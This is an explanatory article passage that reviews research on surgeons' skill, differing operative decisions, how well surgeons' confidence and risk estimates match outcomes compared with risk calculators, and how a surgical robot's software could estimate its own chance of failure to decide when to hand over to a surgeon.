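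*Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout et al., 2023) reviewed 12 studies that compared video ratings with patient outcomes, and counted 11 as finding a positive association. That count makes the evidence look more consistent than it is, because most of the studies examined several outcomes and a study could count as positive if only some of them improved with skill. The 11 include the sleeve gastrectomy study that found no correlation with overall complications. Results for leaks after weight-loss surgery also conflict. In one study, top-rated surgeons had fewer leaks (0.27% against 0.65%), but in another, higher ratings for some steps of the operation were associated with more leaks.

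The size of the difference also varies between studies. In one of those reviewed, 17 surgeons submitted videos of an operation to remove the right side of the colon. The complication rate was 15.5% for the top quarter of surgeons and 20.6% for the bottom quarter. In another study of colon operations, complications occurred in 8.7% of patients whose surgeons passed a video assessment and 25% of those whose surgeons failed it. A Japanese analysis, *Clinical impact of Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System*, measured skill by whether surgeons held a national certificate in keyhole surgery. Among 110,610 patients who had part of the stomach removed, the odds of a leak were about 16% lower when a certified surgeon operated. The odds of death were about 23% lower, but this difference could be due to chance.

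None of the 12 studies in the review concerned gallbladder removal, so they cannot show how much the risk of cutting the main bile duct varies with skill. If that risk varied as much as bypass complications did, a surgeon's risk might be 0.8% instead of 0.3%, and the handover threshold in the earlier example would rise from 1.3% to 1.8%.

Skill also matters in robotic surgery, although the surgeon's hands never touch the instruments. In *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024) studied ten surgeons who used robots to cut tumours out of kidneys. Other surgeons scored video clips of six steps of the operation, and the researchers compared the scores with 569 patients' outcomes. For each additional point on the five-point scale, the share of patients with cancer at the edge of the removed tissue was 8.2 percentage points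 lower, and the share readmitted to hospital within 30 days was 5.7 percentage points lower.

One result was in the opposite direction. The share of patients whose kidney went without blood for more than half an hour was 9.4 percentage points higher for each additional point. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best surgeons may receive the most difficult cases. They adjusted for the complexity of the tumour, but the complexity score was missing for 181 of the 569 patients. If the best surgeons get the hardest cases, hospital records will make them look worse than they are.

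### Different decisions about the same patient

A video shows only what happens after a surgeon has decided to operate. To study the decision, researchers write vignettes (short descriptions of invented patients) and ask many surgeons what they would do. Every surgeon receives the same information, so differences between patients cannot explain differences in their answers.

Surgeons can differ widely in how they would treat the same patient. For *Factors Affecting Surgical Decision-making* (2018), Gunaratnam and Bernstein interviewed 32 surgeons and trainees in Toronto. Nine neurosurgeons suggested six approaches to one case, and six orthopaedic surgeons suggested six approaches to another. The researchers had chosen conditions without a standard treatment, so these cases are probably more controversial than most. *Frailty and Colorectal Surgery* (Maeda, Takahashi and colleagues, 2023) describes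 a study by Daniels and colleagues that used 18 invented patients with different diagnoses, ages and levels of fitness. Agreement on whether to offer surgery fell below 85% in several cases.

Sacks and colleagues (2016), in *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate*, examined whether surgeons' estimates of benefit and harm explain their choices. According to Geurkink, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues (2023), in *Substantial Variation in Decision Making to Perform Subacromial Decompression Surgery*, they found that general surgeons were more likely to operate when they thought benefit was likely and harm unlikely. The threshold formula predicts this. Surgeons with the same attitude to risk may therefore disagree about operating because they estimate the likelihood of benefit and harm differently.

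Geurkink and colleagues then asked whether beliefs about benefit or beliefs about harm mattered more. They surveyed Dutch shoulder surgeons about an operation that makes more room for the tendons under the bony top of the shoulder. Trials have found that the operation relieves pain no better than placebo surgery or treatment without surgery. The researchers invited 202 members of a professional society and analysed answers from 64 surgeons and trainees. Depending on the patient, 4% to 25% said they would operate.

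Surgeons who would operate typically put the chance of benefit at 70% to 79%, while those who would not put it at 15% to 29%. Their estimates of harm were much closer together, at 3% to 9% and 8% to 13% respectively. Age, experience and type of hospital did not predict the decision. Surgeons who would operate mostly gave reasons to do with the patient, such as more than a year of pain. Those who declined were more likely to say that surgery was not indicated or that other treatment was better.

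The researchers also divided each respondent's estimated chance of benefit by the estimated chance of harm, then calculated the break-even ratio, at which the researchers' model gave an even chance of operating. This ratio was 32 for a woman who had already had the operation once and 33 for a 51-year-old painter. They did not calculate it for the other two patients because so few respondents would operate on them.

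Few of the surgeons can have been applying the threshold formula with a ratio of 32, which would mean that they considered a complication 32 times as bad as pain relief is good. Those who would operate on the painter gave median estimates of a 79% chance of benefit and an 8% chance of harm, a ratio of about 10. Those who would not operate gave median estimates of 20% and 13%, a ratio of about 1.5. The break-even point describes the whole group, and it is high partly because three-quarters of the respondents declined to operate on the painter.

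Beliefs about benefit therefore seem to be the main source of disagreement. But surgeons may decide first and then choose estimates that fit the decision, as Geurkink and colleagues point out. The question was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely the operation was to reduce pain rather than how much it increased the chance of pain relief. A surgeon who has seen three-quarters of patients improve after surgery could honestly answer 75%, even if just as many would have improved after a sham operation. The formula requires the difference between those two rates, which may be zero.

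### Habit or skill?

In *Factors influencing UK arthroplasty surgeons' decision‐making*, Nurek, Musbahi and colleagues (2025) studied how UK surgeons choose between replacing a whole knee joint and replacing only the worn inner half. They varied five features of the patient: age, obesity, the site of the pain, general health and the condition of a ligament inside the knee. Each feature had two values, which gave 32 combinations. Eighty-three consultant surgeons rated all 32 patients on a scale from −5 (definitely a total replacement) to +5 (definitely a partial one).

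A damaged ligament moved the average answer 1.93 points towards total replacement. The next strongest influence was how often surgeons performed partial replacements in their own practice. Those who did so relatively often leaned 1.26 points further towards partial replacement than those who did so less often. The patient's age moved the answer by only 0.57 points and severe illness by 0.46. For three of the 32 patients no option received a majority, and for another 13 the majority was no larger than 55%.

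Nurek and colleagues see the influence of usual practice as a sign of training, experience and habit, but it could also reflect skill. They cite evidence that surgeons who often perform partial replacements get better results with them than surgeons who rarely do. A surgeon with little practice in the partial operation may be right to recommend the total one, at least if no more practised colleague is available. But a surgeon who has never reconsidered what they learned in training would make the same recommendation.

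Vignettes can't settle this question because nobody operates on the invented patient. There is no outcome to show who was right, or whether a respondent who expects a good result would achieve one. Vignettes also include the examination and scan findings, so a surgeon who would have missed those signs in a real patient can still answer well. Neither the Dutch nor the British survey measured risk attitude, so its effect can't be separated from those of other unmeasured factors.

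Surgeons may also decide differently when the patient is real. The British surgeons favoured the partial operation in 57% of their answers, but it made up a median of 23% of their knee replacements. This comparison is not a fair test of vignettes, because the researchers gave all the invented patients several features that suit a partial replacement. Nurek and colleagues also cite studies in which answers to vignettes closely matched decisions under more realistic conditions. A more basic problem is that surgeons can be inconsistent. Geurkink and colleagues mention research in which the same surgeons gave different answers when they saw identical cases again later, so some of the variation between surgeons may have nothing to do with skill, beliefs or values.

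Response rates were also low. In the Dutch survey, 39% of those invited took part, and in the British survey, 16% completed the first set of cases. Surgeons with a strong interest in the operation may have been more likely to reply.

### Telling the causes apart in hospital records

Economists have tried to solve the problem with records of real patients, which let them compare outcomes. In *Diagnosing Expertise* (2017), Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied caesarean sections using New Jersey birth records. Their model separates a doctor's skill at performing the operation from the doctor's skill at deciding who needs it. Better operating skill makes a caesarean more attractive for every patient, so it raises the rate for both low-risk and high-risk births. Better decisions move operations from low-risk births to high-risk ones.

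Suppose that 80% of births are low-risk and 20% high-risk. One doctor performs caesareans in 15% of low-risk births and 90% of high-risk ones. Another performs them in 25% and 50%. Both have an overall rate of 30%, but the first doctor's decisions follow the patient's risk much more closely. Currie and MacLeod measured this by estimating each woman's risk from her medical record and checking how strongly each doctor's decisions depended on it. They concluded that better decision-making would mean fewer caesareans for women at the lowest risk, more for those at the highest, and healthier births.

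The test works only for doctors who operate on some patients and turn others away. Adams, Brown, Clark and Davis all operate on everyone, so it could not be used to distinguish them. If Davis began to turn patients away, the test would show that his decisions were not closely tied to risk, because he would refuse about as many from the 60% group as from the 15% group. The test can also underrate a doctor who notices something important missing from the record, because that doctor's decisions will seem less closely tied to risk than they are.

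Amitabh Chandra and Douglas Staiger (2020), in *Identifying Sources of Inefficiency in Healthcare*, compared hospitals that treated heart attack patients by restoring blood flow to the heart. Some hospitals are better at this and so have good reason to do it more often, which economists call comparative advantage. Others may do it often because they require too little expected benefit before treating a patient. Chandra and Staiger used patients' outcomes to separate the two explanations. If two hospitals treat similar patients equally often but one hospital's patients gain less, that hospital must require less expected benefit.

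Adams and Brown show why this works. They perform the same 200 operations, but her patients gain 550 points in total and his gain 300. A hospital could not detect the problem from his average result alone, because his patients still gain 1.5 points each. It has to look at the 100 patients who need the operation least, because the loss is among them.

Chandra and Staiger found large differences between hospitals in both expertise and thresholds. Most hospitals overused the treatment, partly because they had wrong beliefs about how good they were at it. If that is also true of surgeons, many are like Brown. But his patients have the same outcomes as those of Clark, who knows her results and minds complications less. Telling the two apart would require asking them what they think their complication rates are and comparing their answers with the records. Each surgeon would need to have done enough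 operations for a complication rate to be measured.

Doctors do not assign treatments at random, so patients who receive an operation may differ from those who don't in ways that are missing from the records. If the best surgeons attract the hardest cases, as Wang and colleagues suspect in kidney surgery, an analysis that doesn't fully adjust for case difficulty will underestimate their skill. It could then make a justified operation look like overuse.

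### When both surgeons are right

Suppose Brown learns his true complication rate and raises his threshold to 25%. He then operates on 100 of the 200 patients, while Adams still operates on all 200. Both surgeons are now doing the best they can for their patients, though an auditor might suspect Adams of needless surgery because she operates twice as often. If the hospital imposed a single threshold on both, either her patients or his would be worse off.

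Sending the 100 patients with a 15% chance to Adams might be better still. She can help them and Brown can't, so the difference in their skills is a reason to change who operates rather than how often. This works only if she has time for the extra patients and the wait doesn't harm them.

Surgeons' operation rates can also differ because patients want different things. One patient with occasional pain may prefer to live with it, while another with the same chance of benefit may want the operation. If they see different surgeons and both respect their wishes, the rates will differ without anyone having made a mistake.

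Skill is a much weaker defence for operating when good trials show that the operation doesn't work. A surgeon with fewer complications does less harm with the Dutch shoulder operation, but that doesn't make the operation work. But Geurkink and colleagues note that earlier trials excluded patients with severe partial tears of a shoulder tendon. Respondents were most willing to operate on the two invented patients with partial tears, perhaps because they thought the trial results might not apply to these patients. Without a trial in such patients, nobody can say whether those surgeons were wrong.

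## Whether surgeons' confidence matches their results

Dr Brown did harm because he believed that his results were as good as Dr Adams's. Research on real surgeons has found both underconfidence and overconfidence. They overestimate how many patients will die, but underestimate how often the bowel joins they have just made will leak. Some cut the main bile duct because they are sure that it is the cystic duct. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of confidence.

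### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy distinguish three errors that earlier research had often treated as one. Overestimation means thinking one's own performance is better than it is. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high among other people. Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is correct.

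Suppose 4 of Brown's last 50 patients had a complication, a rate of 8%. If he thinks the rate is 4%, he overestimates his skill. If he thinks he is one of the five best surgeons among the 20 at his hospital but ranks fifteenth, he overplaces himself. If he is nearly certain that his long-run rate lies between 7% and 9%, he is overprecise, because with 4 complications in 50 operations, that rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

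Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe that others did better. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their scores yet believe that they did better than others. Evidence that surgeons overestimate their skill would therefore not show that they rank themselves too high among other surgeons.

Most studies of surgeons measure the three only indirectly, by comparing a surgeon's estimate of the risk to a particular patient with what happened. An estimate that is too low may mean that the surgeon overrated their own skill, but they may also have misjudged how ill the patient was or how dangerous the operation is, whoever performs it.

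### Predicting deaths

Surgeons usually estimate risk by "gestalt", an overall judgement that combines test results, the patient's appearance and memories of similar cases. In *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, Yang, Mullan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 studies of such judgements, covering 33,657 patients. They measured ranking with the C-statistic, which is the chance that the surgeon had given a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They measured calibration by dividing the average predicted risk by the actual rate, so a value of 2 means that surgeons expected twice as many deaths as occurred.

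Surgeons ranked patients fairly well, with C-statistics between 0.70 and 0.90 in eight studies, but their calibration was worse. In five of the six studies that allowed the calculation, they overestimated deaths in the weeks after surgery by factors of about 1.5 to 2.2. The exception was a study in which 12 surgeons read descriptions of only 30 patients. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons’ perception of postoperative outcomes* (Dilaver, Gwilym and colleagues, 2019), an earlier review of 27 studies and 20,898 patients, reached the same conclusion about deaths. The two reviews share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

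The largest study of deaths in both reviews followed 5,099 patients who had heart surgery. Surgeons predicted that 5.6% would die, and 3.3% died within 30 days. But nobody had told the surgeons what period to consider, and about 7% had died by the end of a year, more than they predicted. Yang and colleagues suggest that surgeons may have a period longer than 30 days in mind when they answer.

That can't be the whole explanation, because surgeons in a study of leg amputations estimated deaths separately for 30 days and for one year, and both estimates were too high. Consultants expected 1.8 times as many deaths as occurred in the first 30 days and 1.2 times as many in the first year. Surgeons may also exaggerate the danger as a precaution, or remember the patients who died more vividly than those who went home.

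A surgeon who estimates every risk at twice its true value can still rank patients perfectly by risk, but will make bad decisions. If an operation is worthwhile whenever the risk of death is below 10%, this surgeon will turn away everyone whose true risk is between 5% and 10%. This kind of overcaution also harms patients, as the declined donor hearts showed.

Both reviews cover only patients who had surgery. If surgeons turn away the patients they consider most at risk, the reviews contain no surgical outcomes against which to check those risk estimates.

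### Complications and the surgeon's own work

Surgeons are less good at predicting complications in general. For the weeks after surgery, Yang and colleagues found C-statistics from 0.64 to 0.78 and no consistent lean towards optimism or pessimism. In a German study of 1,077 patients, surgeons overestimated the risk by 29% for planned operations and underestimated it by 21% for emergencies. These errors partly cancelled out, so the surgeons' overall estimate looked accurate, at 1.09 times the number of complications that occurred.

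Surgeons most clearly underestimate the risk of a complication that depends partly on their own work. After removing a piece of bowel, a surgeon joins the two ends, and the join sometimes leaks. Dilaver and colleagues found two studies, with 274 patients, in which surgeons estimated the risk of a leak just after making the join. In one, they expected leaks in 7.8% of patients, but 13.6% had them. In the other, they expected leaks in 5%, but 9.6% had them. They also could not tell which joins would leak. In the second study, their C-statistic was 0.4, slightly worse than guessing, while an online calculator scored 0.84.

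This is closer to surgeons overestimating their own skill than anything in the research on deaths, but the evidence is thin. The second study had only 83 patients, about eight of whom had leaks. Also, if surgeons expect a join to fail, they redo it or choose another operation, so the joins that remain all look sound to them. This makes it difficult for any surgeon to rank the joins by risk, but it doesn't explain why the average estimate was about half the true rate.

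Dilaver and colleagues report that surgeons also consistently overestimated how much function, pain relief and satisfaction patients would gain from spinal, orthopaedic and brain surgery. Surgeons rarely follow patients for more than a year, so they may not learn of disappointing results. Overestimating the benefit makes B too large in the threshold formula, which makes the treatment threshold too low. A surgeon who overestimates the risk of death can therefore still operate too often.

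Rare complications seem to be harder to predict than common ones. A study of 2,558 thyroid operations found that surgeons were better at predicting low calcium levels, which affected 28.3% of patients, than lasting damage to the glands that control calcium, which affected 2.5%. Injury to the main bile duct is roughly a tenth as common as this gland damage.

### Surgeons against calculators

Risk calculators turn a patient's age, illnesses, test results and planned operation into a probability. The best known comes from the American College of Surgeons' National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), which collects results from hundreds of hospitals. Another, POTTER, uses machine learning and is meant for emergency surgery. Yang and colleagues compared nine studies of deaths, and in each, at least one calculator ranked patients by risk better than surgeons did. The average gain in the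 C-statistic, which measures the accuracy of that ranking, was small, about 0.05. For complications, calculators did better in five of seven studies.

In *Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators*, Huckaby, Dadashzadeh and colleagues (2022) tested both calculators on difficult emergency cases. Seventeen surgeons at a large Pittsburgh hospital estimated risks for 150 patients just before operating.

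| Outcome within 30 days | Observed rate | Median estimate: surgeons | Median estimate: POTTER | Median estimate: NSQIP | C-statistic: surgeons / POTTER / NSQIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 15% | 8.5% | 4.8% | 7% | 0.84 / 0.85 / 0.82 |
| Kidney failure needing dialysis | 10% | 10% | 1% | 2% | 0.80 / 0.72 / 0.69 |
| More than 48 hours on a ventilator | 30% | 10% | 10% | not compared | 0.87 / 0.88 / not compared |
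| Abscess in the abdomen | 9% | 15% | 3% | not compared | 0.51 / 0.63 / not compared |

The surgeons ranked patients by risk of death as well as the calculators did and predicted kidney failure better, but they could hardly predict who would get an abscess. Huckaby and colleagues conclude that both surgeons and calculators underestimated the risk of death, which would contradict the two reviews.

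However, a median is a poor guide to calibration when a few patients carry most of the risk. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have a 5% risk of death and the other 20 have a 55% risk. A surgeon who estimates every risk exactly right will have a median estimate of 5%, although about 15 of the 100 patients will die. By the method in the table, this surgeon would appear to underestimate deaths threefold. The Pittsburgh figures are therefore better evidence of how well surgeons rank patients by risk than of whether surgeons are too optimistic.

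Researchers in Boston sent surgeons a one-question text message just before an operation, asking whether the patient's risk of a complication or death was lower than average, average or higher than average. The American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician's Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (2023) describes the results for 216 patients. The surgeons' answers had a C-statistic of 0.70, compared with 0.83 for a model based on NSQIP data. Adding the answers to the model left its C-statistic at 0.83, although Yang and colleagues list 0.86 to 0.87 for the combination.

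The test somewhat favoured the calculator, because surgeons had to choose from three answers while the calculator could give any probability, and because the researchers built it from the records of 9,182 patients at the same hospital. The surgeons' answers also can't show whether they were optimistic, because "higher than average" is not a number to compare with a complication rate.

### Experience and feedback

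Senior surgeons would be the most overconfident if confidence grew with experience and accuracy did not. Studies disagree on whether accuracy improves with experience. In the Boston study, fully trained surgeons had a C-statistic of 0.72 and trainees 0.56. Consultants also did better than trainees in the amputation study. But in a British study, the most junior trainees scored 0.85 and consultants 0.76, and Dilaver and colleagues found a trend in favour of trainees in three of four studies. Few of these comparisons included enough surgeons to separate the effect of experience from individual habits. In the British study, for example, 24 people made 92% of the predictions.

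Feedback may matter more. The same British researchers told surgeons what had happened to their patients, then asked them to predict complications in a second group of patients. The surgeons' C-statistic rose from 0.78 to 0.90. The second group may have been slightly easier to predict, since the C-statistic of a standard scoring system also rose, but only from 0.76 to 0.79.

During an operation, surgeons also learn things about the patient's risk that could not have been entered into any calculator beforehand. In four of the five studies that asked surgeons to estimate risk before and after surgery, the later estimates were more accurate. In one of these studies, the death rate was 6.3% among patients whose risk estimate the surgeon had clearly raised by the end of the operation, compared with 2.4% among the rest.

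### When the calculator is the yardstick

Some studies compare surgeons' risk estimates only with a calculator's, not with patient outcomes. Healy, Davis and Pei (2018) gave trainees seven complicated cases from practice. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Internists, surgeons both overestimate risk; researcher calls for curriculum revamp*, the 76 surgical and 76 internal medicine trainees overestimated risks by an average of 26 to 33 percent compared with the NSQIP calculator. CTSNet's *Comparison of Internal Medicine and General Surgery Residents' Assessments of Risk* reports that the surgical trainees were more confident in their estimates but less likely to use published risk models. The trade publication OR Manager adds that the two groups made errors of similar size.

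The surgical trainees were surer than the medical trainees without being more accurate. This is one of the few results that bear on overprecision, but it doesn't establish that the surgical trainees were too sure, because the medical trainees may have been too hesitant. To find out, researchers would have to ask each trainee for a range that they are 90% certain contains the true risk, and count how often it does.

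In another study, by contrast, clinicians underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it, relative to a calculator. Bronsert, Lambert-Kerzner and colleagues (2020), in *The value of the “Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System” (SURPAS)*, had nine clinicians in Colorado use the calculator with 197 patients, nearly all of whom were considering planned surgery. The clinicians said that the calculated risk was what they had expected in 101 cases, higher than expected in 37 and lower in 27. The patients whose calculated risk differed from expectations tended to be at higher risk. Their median risk of a complication was 10.7% where the calculated risk was higher than expected and 6.3% where it was lower, compared with 1.8% where it matched.

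So these surgeons recognised low-risk patients, overestimated moderate risks and underestimated high ones. But they answered after seeing the calculator's figure, and people easily convince themselves that they expected a number they have just read.

In both studies, "overestimated" means "higher than the calculator's estimate", but the calculator can be wrong. An analysis of 2.7 million operations, summarised in OR Manager, found that NSQIP slightly overestimated complications for patients at the lowest and highest risk and underestimated them for those in between, until its makers corrected it. For the same patients in Pittsburgh, POTTER estimated a typical risk of death of 4.8%, while NSQIP estimated 7%.

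Even a perfectly calibrated calculator predicts the average surgeon's results. If a surgeon has half the average complication rate and estimates half the calculator's figure, she is right, but a study that uses the calculator as its standard will record her as overconfident. The same study will record a surgeon as accurate if he gives the calculator's figure, even if his patients do worse. A calculator also uses only the data entered into it. Huckaby and colleagues note that many of their patients had received transplants or arrived late from other hospitals, which the calculators capture poorly or not at all.

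### Showing surgeons the numbers

If wrong estimates lead to wrong decisions, better estimates should change what surgeons do. *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making* reports a randomized experiment that tested this. Researchers gave a national sample of American surgeons written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. According to ECRI's *Use of a Risk Calculator Could Improve Judgment of Operative Risk* (2016), 395 surgeons also saw figures from a risk calculator and 384 did not.

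Surgeons who saw the calculator's figures gave estimates that varied less and were more accurate, but accuracy here means closeness to the calculator, so the improvement is hardly surprising. The more interesting result is that they were no more or less likely to recommend an operation.

Surgeons may have revised their risk estimates without crossing the threshold at which they would change their decisions. If an operation is worthwhile as long as the risk of a serious complication is below 30%, a surgeon who lowers an estimate from 24% to 16% has no reason to change the decision. But the researchers had chosen uncertain cases, so some surgeons should have been close enough to the threshold for a new estimate to matter. The calculator may also have addressed the wrong disagreement, since it gives the risk of operating, whereas the Dutch shoulder surgeons differed mainly in how much benefit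 they expected.

A later experiment with urologists had the same outcome. Risk figures and charts reduced the variation in their estimates but did not substantially change their recommendations, according to UroToday's *The Effect of Visual and Numeric Risk Information on Surgeon Behavior*. A follow-up, *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, examined gist, the overall impression that an option is safe or dangerous. A surgeon can accept that a risk is 16% instead of 24% and still consider the operation "risky but necessary".

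In the Colorado study of real consultations, the calculator changed the clinician's decision about operating in 3 of 197 visits. Surgeons interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* described using calculators to confirm their own estimates or to persuade patients of a choice the surgeons had already made. One said calculators are useful if "you want to stack the deck against surgery".

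### Certainty at the moment of cutting

All these estimates concern the patient's outcome over weeks or longer. The decision to clip a duct depends instead on the surgeon's belief, formed in minutes, that it is the cystic duct.

In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) examined 252 injuries using operation notes, X-rays and 22 videos. They attributed 97% of the injuries mainly to a visual illusion and 3% to faulty technique. In the most common type, the surgeon deliberately and competently cut the main duct, believing it was the cystic duct. Many operation notes described the procedure as routine. Surgeons recognised only a quarter of the injuries before the operation ended.

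This is overprecision, which has little to do with overestimating one's technical skill. A surgeon with excellent technique who misidentifies a duct will still cut the wrong one, so the skill ratings in the Michigan videos could not have detected the problem.

Way and colleagues studied only injuries, and they knew how each operation had ended when they looked for its cause. Surgeons presumably feel just as sure in the operations that go well. If a surgeon feels certain every time and cuts the wrong duct in 3 of 1,000 operations, the certainty is justified 99.7% of the time. That is very little overconfidence on average, but the surgeon can't use the feeling to identify the three bad cases. In 100 operations on badly scarred gallbladders, each with a 5% risk of the same error, a surgeon who felt just as certain would be wrong about five times.

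Experienced surgeons have ways of not relying on how confident they feel. In *Slowing Down When You Should* (2007), Carol-anne Moulton, a surgeon in Toronto, and her colleagues proposed that expertise includes knowing when to switch from routine to slow, deliberate work. Experts do much of an operation almost automatically, which frees their attention. In later interviews and observations, Moulton's group found that surgeons plan some of the slow moments before the operation, because they know which step is dangerous. At other times, they slow down in response to something unexpected, such as bleeding or a structure in an odd place. They may stop altogether, ask for quiet or end a conversation.

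These studies describe how surgeons work but don't measure how many injuries slowing down prevents. Combined with the findings on illusions, they suggest that planned pauses are safer than unplanned ones. A surgeon who slows down only when something looks wrong will not slow down when the main duct looks exactly like the cystic duct. The critical view of safety is a planned pause that includes a test, and it applies whether or not the surgeon has doubts.

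### Judging one's own technique

Studies of self-assessment come closest to testing whether people overestimate their skill. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies of doctors from various specialties. In 13 of 20 comparisons, doctors' own ratings had little or no relationship to outside measures, or an inverse one. Several studies found that the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones rated themselves least accurately.

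Surgical trainees judged themselves more accurately in *Resident Self-Assessment of Operative Performance* (Ward, MacRae and colleagues, 2003). Twenty-six senior trainees performed a stomach operation on pigs and rated their own performance. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with those of experts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.63 after the trainees watched videos of their own operations. Trainees evidently have some sense of how well they have operated, and watching themselves improves it.

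However, a correlation cannot show overestimation, because trainees who all rated themselves a point too low could still match the experts' ranking perfectly. The finding that the weakest doctors overrate themselves most does not necessarily mean they are especially poor judges of their own skill, because the same pattern would appear if no doctor knew their own level. For example, the Michigan surgeons' peer ratings ran from 2.6 to 4.8. If all of them had rated themselves 3.7, the weakest would have appeared to overrate themselves by 1.1 points and the best to underrate themselves by the same amount.

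Some trainees appear to have too little confidence. The American Medical Association's *Residents may feel less confident but aren't less competent* cites research in which only 72% of surgical trainees thought their ability was appropriate to their level. It also reports there is no evidence that those now finishing training are less competent than earlier generations.

### Who is overconfident, and about what

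The evidence suggests that surgeons are overconfident about some things but not others. They expect more deaths than occur. Overconfidence is clearest when they predict the success of their own work, such as whether a bowel join will hold or how much a patient will benefit, though the evidence on leaks comes mostly from two small studies. Surgical trainees are more confident in their risk estimates than trainees in medicine but no more accurate, and many doubt their ability to operate. Surgeons did not rank themselves against their colleagues in any of these studies, so the results cannot show whether they would rank themselves too high. Chandra and Staiger found that hospitals have wrong beliefs about their own expertise, which is suggestive, but their finding concerns heart attack care at the level of institutions, not individual surgeons.

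The handover threshold depends on h, the surgeon's chance of failing at the step. If surgeons underestimated their risk with scarred gallbladders as much as they underestimate leaks, they would put it at 2.5% instead of the true 5%, and the robot would hand over above 3.5% instead of 6%. If they doubled the true figure, as some do with deaths, the threshold would be 11% and the robot would keep cutting when it should stop.

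Nobody has measured which of these errors surgeons make about bile ducts, and the injuries are too rare for a surgeon to find out from experience. A hospital would do better to estimate h from the pooled records of many surgeons operating on similar gallbladders than to ask the surgeon at the console.

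## How a system can estimate its own chance of failure

To apply the handover rule, the robot needs an estimate of f, its chance of failing at the step in the current case. The software has to infer f from signs such as a low output probability, disagreement between several networks, or an unexpected change in the camera image.

### Hidden anatomy and missing experience

A system may be unsure which tube is the cystic duct because fat covers the junction or blood blurs the picture. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from the case itself, so an expert looking at the same picture would hesitate too, and training the system on another thousand gallbladders would help little. A system may also be unsure because its training data contained too few similar patients, for example none with an artery crossing in front of the duct. This is epistemic uncertainty. An expert might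 find the same picture easy, and more training data would help the system.

Whether a handover is likely to help depends on why the system is uncertain. If the anatomy is hidden, the surgeon can't see it either, so a handover alone may not help. If the system lacks training examples, taking a second look adds little, but the surgeon may recognise the anatomy at once.

Software can separate the two when it produces several predictions for the same picture. Suppose it produces ten estimates of the probability that a tube is the cystic duct. If all ten are 50%, they agree that the picture is ambiguous. If five are 2% and five are 98%, the average is again 50%, but each estimate is nearly certain and they contradict one another. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, uses a standard formula to tell these situations apart:

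uncertainty from lack of data = H(average estimate) − average of H(each estimate)

H is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. For ten estimates of 50%, the result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the contradictory estimates, it is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 bits. All ten estimates may share the same mistake, so a result of zero does not prove that there is enough data.

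### Calibration and ranking

A useful estimate of f, like a surgeon's estimate of risk, has to be calibrated and rank cases well. A score can do either without the other. The table shows this with two invented scores for the risk of cutting the wrong tube in 4,000 invented gallbladder operations.

| Anatomy (1,000 cases each) | Cuts that would fail | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 (0.2%) | 0.02% | 2% |
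| Slightly inflamed | 5 (0.5%) | 0.05% | 2% |
| Inflamed | 20 (2%) | 0.2% | 2% |
| Badly scarred | 53 (5.3%) | 0.53% | 2% |

Score A ranks the groups perfectly, but its risk estimates are a tenth of the true failure rates. Score B gives every case a 2% risk. It is calibrated, because 80 of the 4,000 cuts (2%) would fail, but it gives a clear gallbladder the same risk as a scarred one.

With a handover threshold of 1.3%, a robot using Score A never hands over, and all 80 failures happen. A robot using Score B hands over every case. If an engineer discovers the error in Score A and multiplies its figures by ten, the robot keeps only the 2,000 easier cases, of which 7 fail. No such correction can fix Score B, because it contains no information about which cases are dangerous.

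### Scores from one network or several

A network that sorts pictures into categories produces one raw number per category. A formula called softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, which gives values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Raw numbers of 4 for "cystic duct" and 0 for "artery" become 98% and 2%.

The values a network gives to each label look like probabilities but often aren't reliable ones. Training rewards the network for giving the correct label a high value, and it can keep pushing the values up even after the network labels nearly every training picture correctly, which makes them too high on new pictures. The values also have to add up to 100% across the available labels. If the only labels are "cystic duct" and "artery" and the tube is the main bile duct, the network still divides 100% between two wrong answers.

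The usual correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide the raw numbers by a constant, chosen so that the probabilities match the observed frequencies in cases the network did not train on. A constant of 2 turns the 98% into 88%. With two categories, scaling never changes the order of the cases, so it can repair Score A's kind of error but not Score B's. When Maganti applied temperature scaling to a network that traces blood vessels in retinal photographs, it did not improve the choice of which pixels to refer to a human. Maganti concludes that calibration is the wrong target for such decisions, which is right if a human will check a fixed share of cases, such as the most uncertain quarter. But the handover threshold is an actual probability, so a robot that compares it with an uncalibrated score will hand over too often or too rarely.

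Monte Carlo dropout estimates a network's uncertainty from how much its answers vary across many runs on the same picture. The answers vary because of dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's internal units at each step so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but here they leave it on. The method needs only one trained network, though every decision takes many runs.

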